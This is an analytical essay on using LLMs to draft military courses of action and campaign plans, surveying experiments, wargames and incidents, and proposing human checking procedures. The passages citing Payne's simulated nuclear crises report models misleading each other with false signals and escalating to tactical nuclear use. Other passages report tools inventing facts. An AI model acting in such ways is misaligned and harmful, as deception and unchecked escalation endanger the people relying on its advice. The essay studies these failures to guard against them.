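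The best evidence of the agent's value came in the sixth turn, when it predicted a fuel shortage that the supply planners had missed at a staging base, while there was still time to change the plan. But the officers had to correct the agent repeatedly. For instance, they made the enemy more lethal when the agent underestimated the number of missiles in a salvo. The exercise also gave the COAs scores such as 8 out of 10 for tempo and 7 out of 10 for sustainability, which have the same problems as any weighted matrix.

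A smaller experiment at the college found that the wording of prompts can bias the result. *Accelerating Decision-Making*, by Weist, Kepley and Braxton Musgrove, another student, describes it in Small Wars Journal. For the first COA, the staff gave the AI a detailed account of every friendly action, and the results consistently favoured the friendly side. For the second, they ran two agents in parallel, and the one that received only the main effort and key tasks gave more realistic results. This matters when comparing COAs because staffs tend to describe their favourite plan in the most detail, and it could win the war game partly for that reason. Each COA should get a prompt of the same form and roughly the same length.

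The same experiment also caught the staff in a mistake. In one turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to hold down an enemy force of more than five. The AI left the battalion with 75% of its combat power and the enemy with 40%, which the officers thought far too optimistic. When they asked for its reasoning, it turned out that the AI had counted the full effect of the artillery and aircraft supporting the battalion, while the officers had unconsciously assumed that the support would achieve little. They ran the turn again with different levels of support:

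| Artillery | Close air support | Battalion's remaining combat power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 70% |
| Marginal | Effective | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

Weist, Kepley and Musgrove conclude that the AI's original reasoning was sound. The reruns show only that its answers move in a sensible direction when the inputs change, since nobody knows how the battle would have gone. The table still helps the commander set priorities, because it shows roughly what this battalion loses when support goes to another unit. The 75% applies to a battalion that gets all the support. The figure falls to 65% if another unit needs the artillery, and to 55% if the aircraft go elsewhere too.

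### Should AI write the options at all?

Vincenzo Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, makes the most detailed published criticism of COA-GPT. His *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025) compares COA-GPT's scoring with the "body count" that the Pentagon under Robert McNamara used to measure progress in the Vietnam War. Units exaggerated the number of enemy dead to please their superiors, and the count was a poor guide to the enemy's determination to keep fighting. In a later study that Gallitelli cites, only 2% of American commanders considered it an effective measure.

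He argues that COA-GPT's score could mislead commanders in a similar way. It counts destroyed units and bridge crossings but leaves out morale, civilians, uncertainty about where the enemy is, and what happens after the battle. A plan that avoids the enemy's strength may score worse than one that fights through it.

The scoring rules support him. Under them, two plans that each get all 16 friendly units across a bridge can score the same even though one loses seven more of those units. A plan that destroys 17 enemy units and loses ten scores 160 + 170 − 100 = 230 points, and a plan that destroys ten and loses three scores 160 + 100 − 30 = 230. The published rules also include no points for seizing the objective, which was the purpose of the mission.

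The comparison with Vietnam is only partly fair, however. A simulator won't inflate the count to please a superior. COA-GPT also didn't write its plans to maximise the score, which the simulator calculated only after a person had approved the plan. A headquarters could keep the part of COA-GPT that writes options and replace the score. Gallitelli accepts that such tools could produce dozens of COAs in the time a staff needs for two or three. He doesn't want to ban them, and proposes a version that gives ranges and confidence levels instead of a single total.

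The best reply to Gallitelli's warning about numbers is the example of the battalion that kept 75% of its strength, although the article about it doesn't mention him. The officers rejected that result on instinct, but their instinct relied on an unstated assumption about artillery that was as quantitative as the AI's. Because the AI's assumption was explicit, they could question it and change it. Removing the numbers would have left their own assumption hidden. This reply has limits, since changing the artillery figures can't show whether an ally's government is about to collapse. Numbers help expose the assumptions behind an option, but Gallitelli is right that a commander shouldn't choose an option just because it has the highest total.

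A different objection is that planners learn why a plan works by building it. When the bridge breaks or the enemy does something unexpected, a staff that argued over the plan for hours may adapt it faster than one that chose it from a list of generated options. This is plausible and would justify the brigade's decision to work at the map, but none of these experiments tested it. A good test would have some staffs build their own COA and others choose a generated one, then disrupt both plans and compare how well the staffs recover. On the other hand, if Brender is right that staffs usually pad one serious COA with two throwaways, staffs working without AI often have no serious alternatives to compare.

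Whether planners or the AI tool should draft the first course of action (COA) probably depends on how much time there is. A division with 24 hours to plan a river crossing has time for its planners to sketch the first COA by hand. They can then ask the tool to make the best case for giving the bridge to the other brigade, the COA they are least likely to write well themselves. An air battle manager with ten minutes will have to start from the tool's list. In that case, the commander should set limits beforehand, for example that no option may use more than four of the 12 long-range missiles without the commander's approval.

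## Draft campaign plans without hiding the choices

An air battle manager usually learns within hours whether an option worked, while campaign planners may wait years. The wording of a campaign plan can also make a shortage much harder to see than it is in a tactical order.

The order for the river crossing gives named units a place to reach and a deadline, so anyone who checks it against the division's bridging can see that one brigade must wait. A campaign plan instead sets objectives, which are conditions the command wants to bring about, such as an ally that can defend its own ports. It groups activities with a common purpose into lines of effort. It may also define the command's roles, meaning what the headquarters is for, and give each role its own missions and functions. Campaign plans typically use verbs such as "strengthen", "deter" and "enable" without quantities, so a staff can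 add a sixth line of effort without working out what resources it will take from the other five.

Lines of effort still compete with one another. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) contrasts the tactical level, where a force concentrates on a specific task, with the operational level, where a headquarters must coordinate several lines of effort towards a strategic aim. Reinforcing one line may bring a local success while another runs out of strength too early. Delay may preserve forces but lose the initiative. A plan can be consistent, well written and doctrinally correct yet leave out these trade-offs by saying that every line "advances in parallel".

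### Three roles at US Forces Japan

US Forces Japan, the headquarters for American forces stationed there, has used LLMs in its everyday campaign planning. Denzel (2026), a Marine Corps planner in the command's strategic plans branch, writes in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not* that he and his colleagues used the models in live planning cycles to summarise, reframe, draft and revise.

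They worked largely on classified networks, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through the Maven Smart System. They also experimented with Ask Sage, which included some OpenAI models. The department has since dropped Anthropic's products, so planners who repeated the exercise might get different drafts.

The command has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance, carry out policy and conduct diplomacy, often at the same time. These jobs rest on different authorities and have different measures of success. The planners wanted a single account of the command's roles, missions and functions to organise the rest of the plan. The AI models produced one such account after another. Each sorted the tasks neatly and came with a plausible explanation, but each failed in a different place, usually because it made one role subordinate to another.

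Denzel doesn't publish the framings, but we can imagine how they might fail. One that made readiness the command's whole purpose would suit exercises and base defence, but it would treat talks with the Japanese government only as a way to get permission for exercises, and it would give no reason to cancel an exercise for the sake of the alliance. A framing that put the alliance first would give no reason to hold an unpopular exercise that the units badly need. If carrying out policy came first, the plan would be little help on the first night of a war.

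Denzel concludes that the idea of a single framing was at fault, and that better prompts or data would not have helped. The mission covers policy, strategy and tactics at once, and no single logic governs all three. So the planners recommended that the commander accept three roles that don't fit together, each with its own missions and functions, and set priorities separately within each. They did not recommend the best-fitting framing or offer the leading ones as options.

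The article argues for deliberate imbalance, so it is odd that nobody ranked the three roles against each other. Suppose the headquarters has 20 officers free next month. The top priority in one role needs 12 of them and the top priority in another needs 11. Together they need 23, and neither role's priority list shows which role should go short. Denzel answers that the command exists to coordinate responsibilities that it can't merge into one hierarchy. That is reasonable if the authority to rank them lies elsewhere, but the plan should then name the person who decides when two roles need the same officers.

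### How a fluent draft can replace a decision

Denzel draws a wider argument from this experience, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can prove the most important decisions in a campaign right in advance, because cause and effect are too uncertain. More data won't reveal which aim matters most. Someone with authority has to declare it.
2. Before AI, a staff needed a lot of labour to produce a coherent plan, and the slow pace forced planners to dwell on the hard parts.
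3. An LLM makes a coherent draft cheap. Adequate plans become common, and real insight becomes relatively more expensive.
4. The cheap drafts tend to be balanced. They have evenly weighted objectives, symmetrical lines of effort and long lists of tasks, so they are easy to defend.
5. A draft like this looks ready to brief, so a staff may brief it before anyone has set a priority. Denzel has seen staffs proceed as if a coherent AI recommendation were an acceptable substitute for a decision.

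The second step is the most doubtful. Slow drafting may have given planners time to think, but as Denzel himself notes, it also led them to put most of their effort into one polished plan. Planners are probably less willing to throw away a draft that took three weeks than one that took ten minutes.

The last step matters most in practice, because somebody will eventually make any choice the plan leaves out. If three lines of effort need the same engineers and the plan doesn't rank them, the engineers may go to whoever asks first, in which case the commander has lost control of the priority without deciding to give it up.

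### What planners have to give up

Denzel thinks planners must give up three comforts to set clear priorities. One is exhaustiveness. When another page takes little effort to write, staffs keep adding tasks and effects until the plan feels complete, and an LLM can always generate more. A plan with that much detail is hard to change when its assumptions prove wrong.

Planners also have to give up an even balance between purposes, because a commander can prioritise one only by letting another visibly suffer. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament that illustrates why an uneven split can help. Each player divided 100 campaign trips among nine states and won a state by sending more trips there than the opponent. The best of 205 human entries put 21 trips into each of two states and only 3 into each of two others. Against an even split of 11 or 12 trips per state,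 it would win five states to four. When the organisers added entries from LLMs, people still took all of the top ten places. Concentrating trips helps in this game because a heavy loss in a state counts the same as a narrow one. Where the first units at each place provide most of the benefit, an even split can be right.

The third loss is deniability. If the plan names a main effort and an accepted risk, people can trace a bad result to a decision and to whoever made it. This is probably the hardest loss to accept, because particular officers can be blamed. There is also a legitimate reason to be vague, since an ally who reads that it comes third may take offence. A command can keep the diplomatic wording in the version it shares with allies and state the ranking in the version that allocates resources.

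Denzel's method uses the ease of producing drafts to counter the danger they create. Planners generate several internally consistent framings, look for where each one fails, and discard the weak ones early. They then show the commander the drafts along with the failures they found. He wants staffs to do this in a way others can audit, because a routine statement that "judgment cannot be automated" changes nothing by itself.

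### How much of the problem comes from AI

All this comes from one planner's account. Denzel doesn't reproduce any drafts and had no similar staff working without AI to compare against, so readers can't tell how much more balanced the AI drafts were than the plans his colleagues would have written themselves. He concedes that the impulse to balance everything is older than AI, and the critics who accuse defence leaders of spreading forces thinly to avoid hard choices describe much the same habit. An LLM might make this habit easier to fall into without causing it.

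An obvious remedy is to tell the model to rank the objectives, but Denzel says tighter prompts and better data can't fix the failure. Whether that is right depends partly on how models behave when they have to set priorities. Researchers have tested this in choices about patients, charity appeals and business cases, but not campaign plans.

Some results fit his claim that AI is biased towards symmetry. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs of abstract values, such as privacy and truthfulness. When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", between 48% and 100% of each model's answers were neutral. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) reports that a few models gave no clear preference in more than half of their responses to conflicts between values, although models generally put safety ahead of transparency and human autonomy.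 A planner who asks which of five objectives matters most, without adding any detail, is asking a rather similar question.

Models may also avoid a choice after making the judgement that would support it. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) reports an experiment in which two patients needed the same scarce treatment, and one had a history of behaviour such as heavy drinking. Models and people held that patient almost equally responsible for the behaviour, with ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. Most people then gave the treatment to the other patient, but the models usually left it to chance. Extra reasoning didn't bring the models' allocations closer to the human ones.

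However, this balance can disappear when the prompt gives a reason to choose. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had 14 models divide $10,000 among people asking for help. The median model split the money equally every time when the appeals differed only in names that suggested race or gender, but the median rate of equal splits was 3% when the appeals differed in the cause of the need. People whose trouble came from outside causes, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than people whose own choices had caused it. Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised the otherwise identical appeals as a test for bias. Another reading is that equal shares are correct when nothing relevant separates the claims.

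In other experiments, models were more decisive than people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) offered models a coin flip between two patients, which they rarely took. When the models had to pick a patient, between 0.2% and 6% of their answers went against their own majority choice, compared with 17% for people. This seems to contradict the later study of patients, which shares three authors with this one. The wording may explain some of the difference, because the later scenarios stated that one patient would lose the treatment because of past behaviour, while the earlier ones listed only each patient's age, drinking and dependants.

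The form of the request also affects how a model allocates resources. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models choosing among finished allocations often took the one with the highest total benefit, though they did not favour such allocations by default when writing their own. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), limiting the length of answers pushed models further towards efficiency and away from equality. A planner who asks a model to pick a plan from a list could therefore get a less balanced one than the same model would draft itself.

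A model can give a decisive answer that has little to do with the case. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports on a study led by Esade Business School in which seven models chose between pairs of business strategies, such as long-term or short-term growth, in 15,000 simulations. The models usually clustered around the same fashionable answer whatever the details, and ChatGPT sometimes recommended both options. McBride (2026) argues in *Mean Articulation Machines* that LLMs favour the formulations that appear most often in their training text, which would explain this pattern. If most published strategies list several equal lines of effort, a model will tend to do the same. The explanation is plausible, but McBride used similar reasoning to conclude that LLMs could not make scientific breakthroughs, and that conclusion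 is now out of date.

Across these experiments, models often stay neutral when a question is abstract or the claims look alike, but they choose readily when they have a difference to judge by. The results therefore don't support a general bias towards balance. Campaign guidance often resembles the abstract case because it lists worthy objectives without quantities or an order of priority. The balance in the resulting draft may then come from the guidance as much as from the model.

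Denzel is therefore probably too pessimistic about prompts and data. A planner who supplies the shortage, the deadlines and the consequences of waiting should get a less balanced draft. But he is right that a ranking from a model isn't a decision, and a sharply ranked draft could be more dangerous than a balanced one. Readers may notice when a plan has no main effort, but they are less likely to ask who chose the main effort when it has one.

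It is safer to give the model the commander's own priorities in the prompt, although the model may not follow them. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's stated ranking of 16 values into its instructions and tested its choices in concrete dilemmas. The choices often matched the ranking less well than they had without those instructions, and Claude models consistently got worse. The paper cites earlier work in which the same technique improved the match by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. These were moral values, not military objectives, but it still seems wise to give a drafting tool two or three priorities instead of a long ranked list.

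Planners should also be careful about asking a model whether an uneven plan is reasonable. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found that models apply stricter standards of fairness than people do when judging how goods are divided. The models were judging their own share of an imaginary pirate treasure, so the result applies only loosely to military plans. Even so, an AI reviewer might object to an imbalance that the commander intended.

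### Four lenses at Space Command

US Space Command tried something close to Denzel's method three months before he published it. From 18 to 21 November 2025, it brought more than 70 leaders together to prepare material for its 2026 campaign order, according to its article *USSPACECOM hosts first AI-enabled summit* (2025). Each directorate and subordinate command received the same five campaign objectives and the commander's guidance. Staff chose the doctrine, manuals and other documents for the AI tools to work from.

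Four teams each planned through a different "lens":

- Space Command as a supporting command, which helps another command with its mission
- Space Command as the supported command, which the others help
- cooperation with allies in the multinational Operation Olympic Defender
- joint work among space, cyber and special operations forces

Each team wrote a tentative concept of operations for its lens. The command had three AI tools, and every team used one on the first day and another on the second so that participants could compare results and prompting methods. Staff members then verified the output. Genna Ibsen, an analyst at the command, called this practice "AI generated, human curated". The team that treated Space Command as the supported command found the most ways the rest of the joint force could help.

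The lenses were a good idea because they made the drafts differ in more than wording. Suppose Space Command has one team that can jam enemy satellites, and a regional command needs it in the same week that Space Command does. Under the supporting lens, the team goes to the regional command. Under the supported lens, it stays with Space Command. Comparing the two drafts would reveal a choice that a single draft might have obscured.

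The difficulty comes when someone combines the drafts. U.S. Space Command planned to put the best inputs from the summit into the campaign order. If the editors take the strongest paragraphs from each lens, they could promise the jamming team to both commands. The release doesn't name any objective that the command dropped or deferred as a result of the summit. A public announcement might well leave that out, so the omission doesn't show whether the lenses led to harder choices or only to more options.

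Human checking doesn't necessarily solve this. A staff officer who compares a draft with its sources can catch an invented capability or a misquoted manual. But a sentence like "Space Command will support regional operations while protecting its own systems" contains no such error, so it would pass even if nobody had decided where the jamming team should go.

### A balanced paragraph, rewritten

In an invented example, a regional command has one engineer battalion for 2027, which gives it 12 months of work. Protecting the fuel port would take seven months, extending an airfield five, and building a training range for an allied brigade four. The total is 16 months, so the command is four months short. An LLM that has seen only the objectives might write:

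> The command will strengthen critical infrastructure, expand access to partner airfields and deepen combined training with allies. These efforts reinforce one another and will advance in parallel. The command will provide engineering support as needs emerge and manage risk continuously.

Nothing in this plan is false, but the battalion could start at the port, the airfield or the range and still be following it. If it took "in parallel" literally and spent four months on each, it would finish only the range.

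The planner can instead give the tool the months of work and ask for three drafts, each with a different project first and a note of what goes short:

| First project | Schedule for 2027 | What goes short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Port | Port January to July, airfield August to December | The range waits until 2028 |
| Airfield | Airfield January to May, port June to December | The range waits until 2028, and the port stays exposed five months longer |
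| Range | Range January to April, port May to November | The airfield waits until 2028, and the port stays exposed four months longer |

All three drafts finish the port within the year. The commander therefore has two narrower questions to answer, which are how soon the port must be ready and whether the airfield or the range should wait. (The planner should also ask for a draft that leaves the port until 2028, in case the tool has assumed that nobody would accept it.) If the commander chooses the first schedule, the paragraph might become:

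> Protecting the fuel port is the command's first priority for 2027. The engineer battalion will work at the port from January to July and at the airfield from August to December. The command defers the training range until January 2028, or until the ally sends its own engineers, if that is sooner. Until the range opens, the allied brigade cannot train at full scale with US units and may fight less effectively beside them. [Combatant commander to confirm acceptance of this risk.]

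This version is longer and much easier to criticize. The ally may protest about the range, and the air staff may ask why the airfield has to wait until August. Those objections are much more useful in December 2026, when the command can still change the schedule, than in April 2027, when the battalion is halfway through its work at the port.

The planner should also protect these sentences from later editing. Lt. Col. McMahan, the Army doctrine writer, told Task & Purpose that he uses AI to adjust a text's reading level and make its tone more approachable. A similar request in a campaign plan could turn "defers the training range until January 2028" into "will develop the training range as conditions allow", which reads more smoothly but omits the decision to defer.

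## Check the draft and guard against over-reliance

An edit that removes a deferral leaves no false statement behind, so someone who checks the new paragraph for accuracy will probably approve it. An invented map line is false, and anyone who compares the draft with the original order will see it immediately. A staff therefore needs several kinds of check. Rereading a draft to see whether it makes sense finds few errors, because LLMs nearly always write text that makes sense.

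| Failure | How it looks in the draft | What exposes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False fact | A plausible name, number or source | Comparison with the original document |
| Wrong arithmetic | A precise time or quantity | A fresh calculation from the original inputs |
| Ignored limit | A plan that would work if resources were plentiful | A count of everything that uses the same resource |
| Omitted risk | No trace at all | A list that people wrote before they saw the draft |
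| Options that lean one way | Several reasonable options of a similar kind | Repeated runs with changed wording |

### Wrong names and wrong times

Most of the errors that the 101st Airborne brigade's section chiefs caught were false facts and bad arithmetic. According to the captains' account for the Modern War Institute, the AI tools gave wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (lines on the map that units use to coordinate an advance) and invented control measures, which are boundaries, lines or areas that tell units where they may move or fire. The invented measures had plausible names but appeared nowhere in the original order. If one battalion fires beyond a line that its neighbour has never heard of, its artillery could kill soldiers on its own side. The captains don't say how many errors the tools made, so their account shows which errors to look for but not how common they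 are.

An error can do more damage once it is in an official format. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays a CNN report that, in the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and found the mistake. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* adds that the US government has no single standard for verifying information from such tools. Checking the report against the original intelligence on the cargo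 might have stopped the operation before any aircraft took off.

The brigade also caught travel times that were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains don't explain the cause, but ignoring the length of the column could produce an error of that size. Suppose 120 vehicles drive 60 kilometres to the river at 20 kilometres an hour, with 100 metres between vehicles. The first vehicle arrives after three hours, but the column is about 12 kilometres long, so the last arrives 36 minutes later. If the order starts the crossing at the three-hour mark, most of the force will still be on the road.

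*Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that in a week-long classified war game in May 2025, Scale AI's Donovan guessed movement times instead of calculating them and could not reason about geography. Scale AI did not fix these problems because the Pentagon programme paid for licences but not for further development. Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, adapted a Palantir platform to write battalion courses of action and found that it misread data and gave inconsistent outputs. Newer AI systems can often write and run a short program to do the arithmetic, which should remove many such errors. But the version on a secure network may lack that feature, and even correct arithmetic will give the wrong answer if the calculation leaves out the length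 of the column.

### "The machine said it was okay"

It is harder to spot when a plan ignores a limit, because every sentence in the plan may be correct. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Maj. Gen. Robert Claude gives an example from DASH-2, in which AI proposed an infrared-guided weapon for a cloudy day. The best-known planning case comes from the Army War College, which educates senior officers. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises there in July 2025.

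On 18 July, officers on a course for theatre army staffs played a war game about US Army Pacific. One team had Donovan, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Earlier experiments had made the organisers wary, so they discouraged the team from using AI at the outset. As soon as the rules allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution. Its plan looked valid but took no account of resource constraints, and the team built on it. Thirty minutes into play, the officers realised they lacked the resources to carry it out. One of them defended the plan anyway, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team adjusted late and nearly lost the game.

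This player had the information, because the team had already found the flaw. Keeping the tool away from the team at the start also did not help much. A delay gives people time to think, but unless they write down their own plan, they have nothing to compare with the tool's.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They describe one team and one remark, and they don't say which resources ran short or how a team without Donovan fared. Officers can also cling to a bad plan that a colonel sketched first. GPT-4o, from 2024, is several generations old, so the game is weak evidence of how well current models plan. It is probably better evidence of how officers treat a confidently worded draft, and a newer model won't necessarily change that.

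In the other exercise, on 1 July, students training as Army strategists wrote proposals for a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. None of them discussed Taiwan. The lead facilitator remarked that students had been leaving it out ever since it faded from the news. Donovan's output didn't mention it either, so the tool that was supposed to broaden the discussion had the same gap as the students. Checking the draft against the scenario couldn't have revealed the omission, because Taiwan wasn't in the scenario.

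### Can a model reason about something new?

Wilcox and Metcalf draw a much larger conclusion from the missing island. They argue that generative AI reasons only by induction, predicting from what it has seen before. Command in war also needs abduction, which they describe as making inferences about problems nobody has met before. They believe these models can't do this because of their design, and that no amount of prompting will help.

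The Taiwan example doesn't support that claim. Taiwan is one of the most familiar subjects in US–China relations, and GPT-4o's training text must have contained a great deal about it. The students, who can presumably reason abductively, missed it too. More likely, the model answered only the question it received. Asking Donovan which regional interests the proposals left out would have tested this, but Wilcox and Metcalf don't report that anyone did.

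The claim is wrong about models in late 2026. AI models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics whose answers were not in any training text. They can also reason about unfamiliar opponents. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models inferred each other's habits from a few turns, misled each other with false signals, and often predicted the next move accurately.

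Payne's games also support a weaker version of the worry. GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint, and its opponents came to predict it. But when GPT-5.2 was losing and a deadline approached, it abruptly escalated. In one game, Gemini's output raised the possibility that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal preparations for a real strike, but gave it too little weight and predicted only another threat. Payne points out that people make the same mistake.

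A mathematician or a computer can check a new proof line by line, but nobody can check a new idea about an enemy's intentions that way before the battle. So planners should ask AI tools for unfamiliar possibilities and treat them as questions to investigate. They shouldn't take a tool's failure to mention a risk as evidence that the risk is absent.

### Do the options lean towards force?

The strategy students ended up with a policy far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. One exercise isn't enough to establish a general tendency, but researchers have tested whether models favour escalation. Such a tendency would affect priorities as well as safety, since a forceful option often uses munitions that another plan needs.

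*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, is from Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. In each escalation scenario, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose one of five options, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of their answers; both of these models are Chinese. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

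Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. That figure overstates the instability, because a model that gives the same answer 80% of the time will give it five times in a row only about a third of the time. More troubling, on 24% of prompts a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices, which a planner who asked only once would not see. Answers also varied with the state in the question. Nuclear options made up 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States, though some of that difference may reflect real doctrine. Without human answers to the same questions, the test can't show whether the models are more aggressive than experts.

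Payne's results look far more alarming. Claude Sonnet 4 used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. (The deadlines came with different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole change.)

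Part of the gap between the studies arises because one counts single recommendations and the other counts whole games. If a model chose nuclear use 2% of the time on each turn, it would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games. This can't explain the results for Claude, which never chose nuclear use in one study but did so in 86% of games in the other. The studies tested different versions of Claude and also set different tasks. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation, while Payne's models had to beat an opponent over many turns. A model that is restrained in a questionnaire may therefore not be restrained in a war game, so a staff should test a tool the way it will use it.

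The wording of the prompt can greatly reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran a 14-day simulation with eight imaginary nations, all played by one small model, Mistral-7B. When they told the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted, the average escalation score fell by 57%. Reducing the randomness of its output lowered the score by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their evidence is thin for so broad a conclusion. They tested only one model and didn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a nation that gave up everything would have scored very well.

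This result also means that whoever writes the prompt can make the options more or less forceful, perhaps without the commander knowing. It's safer to ask for at least one serious option at each level of force, including one that holds forces back. The planner can then run the prompt several times, with and without the deadline, and tell the commander if the recommendation changes.

### Why people accept a bad draft

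Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, whoever produced it. The War College team showed signs of both. It spent half an hour working within Donovan's plan, as it might also have done with a first plan written by a human. One officer then defended the plan because it came from a machine.

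Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the best recent military experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?*. They gave 236 West Point cadets at most ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets could change their answers after seeing advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst. The comparison group was 702 young people with university experience, from nine countries. When the AI advice on an easy image was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, whether the adviser was an AI or a person.

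Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, though they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task in practice, but the difference remained after a statistical adjustment for that.

They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably includes many people who already agreed with the advice and had no reason to switch, because the 516 cadet trials in the count are close to the total number of easy trials with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524). It is therefore weak evidence that distrust is the bigger problem. Distrust can still be deadly. In 1988 the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down, killing 290 people.

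An aircraft with a visible tail is much easier to check than a campaign plan. The experiment by Kahn and colleagues also could test only errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice. Errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning, may matter more in planning.

Better tools won't necessarily solve this. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. For example, a wary staff might catch nine of the ten errors a tool makes in each order, so one reaches the troops. If a better tool makes only four errors but the staff relaxes and catches two, two reach the troops.

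Reports about the missile strike on a school in Minab describe an error of omission. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. The site had once belonged to a military compound. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that an analyst flagged changes there in 2019, but in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database. Staff at US Central Command apparently expected Maven to identify stale intelligence. Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

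Officials also blame a shortened schedule for finalising targets and cuts in civilian-protection staff, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. These accounts rely on unnamed officials, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not establish that AI chose the school. How much each failure contributed remains unknown. But if the staff expected Maven to catch old data, they were relying on a check that the vendor says was not its job. A headquarters should get a written list of what its tool checks, and assign a person to check everything else.

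CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends five safeguards for AI tools that support operational decisions. Commanders should set the times, places and conditions in which staff may use a tool. Operators should train and qualify on it, and units should regularly certify its use. Each unit should have an officer responsible for AI, who should also record errors and harm. Those records would help supply error rates, which even the 101st Airborne captains don't give, though they can list their tools' errors.

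### A checking procedure and its cost

A planning team can combine these checks in five steps:

1. People think first. Before anyone opens the tool, a few planners spend half an hour writing down the likely main effort, the scarcest resources and the worst risks. They later compare this list with the draft. Anything on the list but missing from the draft may be an omitted risk.
2. Each product has a named validator, as the 101st Airborne captains recommend. The validator compares every unit, place and control measure with the original document, not with an AI summary of it.
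3. Someone recomputes the numbers from the original inputs, with a calculator or a spreadsheet. Asking the same model whether its answer is right is a much weaker check, because it may repeat the mistake.
4. Someone traces every resource limit. Suppose the division has 40 fuel trucks, and the order gives 18 to the northern brigade, 14 to the southern brigade and 12 to the artillery on the same morning. Each figure looks reasonable in its own annex, but the total is 44.
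5. Work continues without the tool when necessary. Wilcox and Metcalf advise staff to stop using AI as soon as it weakens their grasp of the plan. A simple test is whether the planner can explain, without notes, who goes short and why. The captains add that staffs should rehearse without their tools, since an enemy may cut the connection.

The Army staff college's mission-analysis experiment gives a rough idea of whether this is worth the time. Two students with AI agents finished three hours sooner than 14 students without them. Suppose four people spend half an hour thinking first, eight people check the draft in parallel for an hour, and two people spend half an hour on corrections. This adds two hours, so the staff still finishes an hour early. It also adds 11 person-hours to the pair's four, for a total of 15, compared with 70 for the large team. The checking figures are guesses, and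 a messy draft could easily use up the remaining hour, but the staff would still save labour even if the guesses were fairly far off.

An experienced officer who can write a one-page change in 20 minutes should just write it, because the full procedure takes more time than it saves. If the staff have time for only some of the checks on a longer order, they should start with resource limits, the boundaries that control fire, and the times when units must meet, because errors in those can stop the operation or kill people.

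A log of what each check catches would help the staff use its time better. If the unit-name check finds no errors in 20 orders while the resource count finds conflicts in a third of them, more people should count resources. Someone should still check a sample of the names, especially after the vendor changes the model.

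## Put the choice to the commander and revisit it

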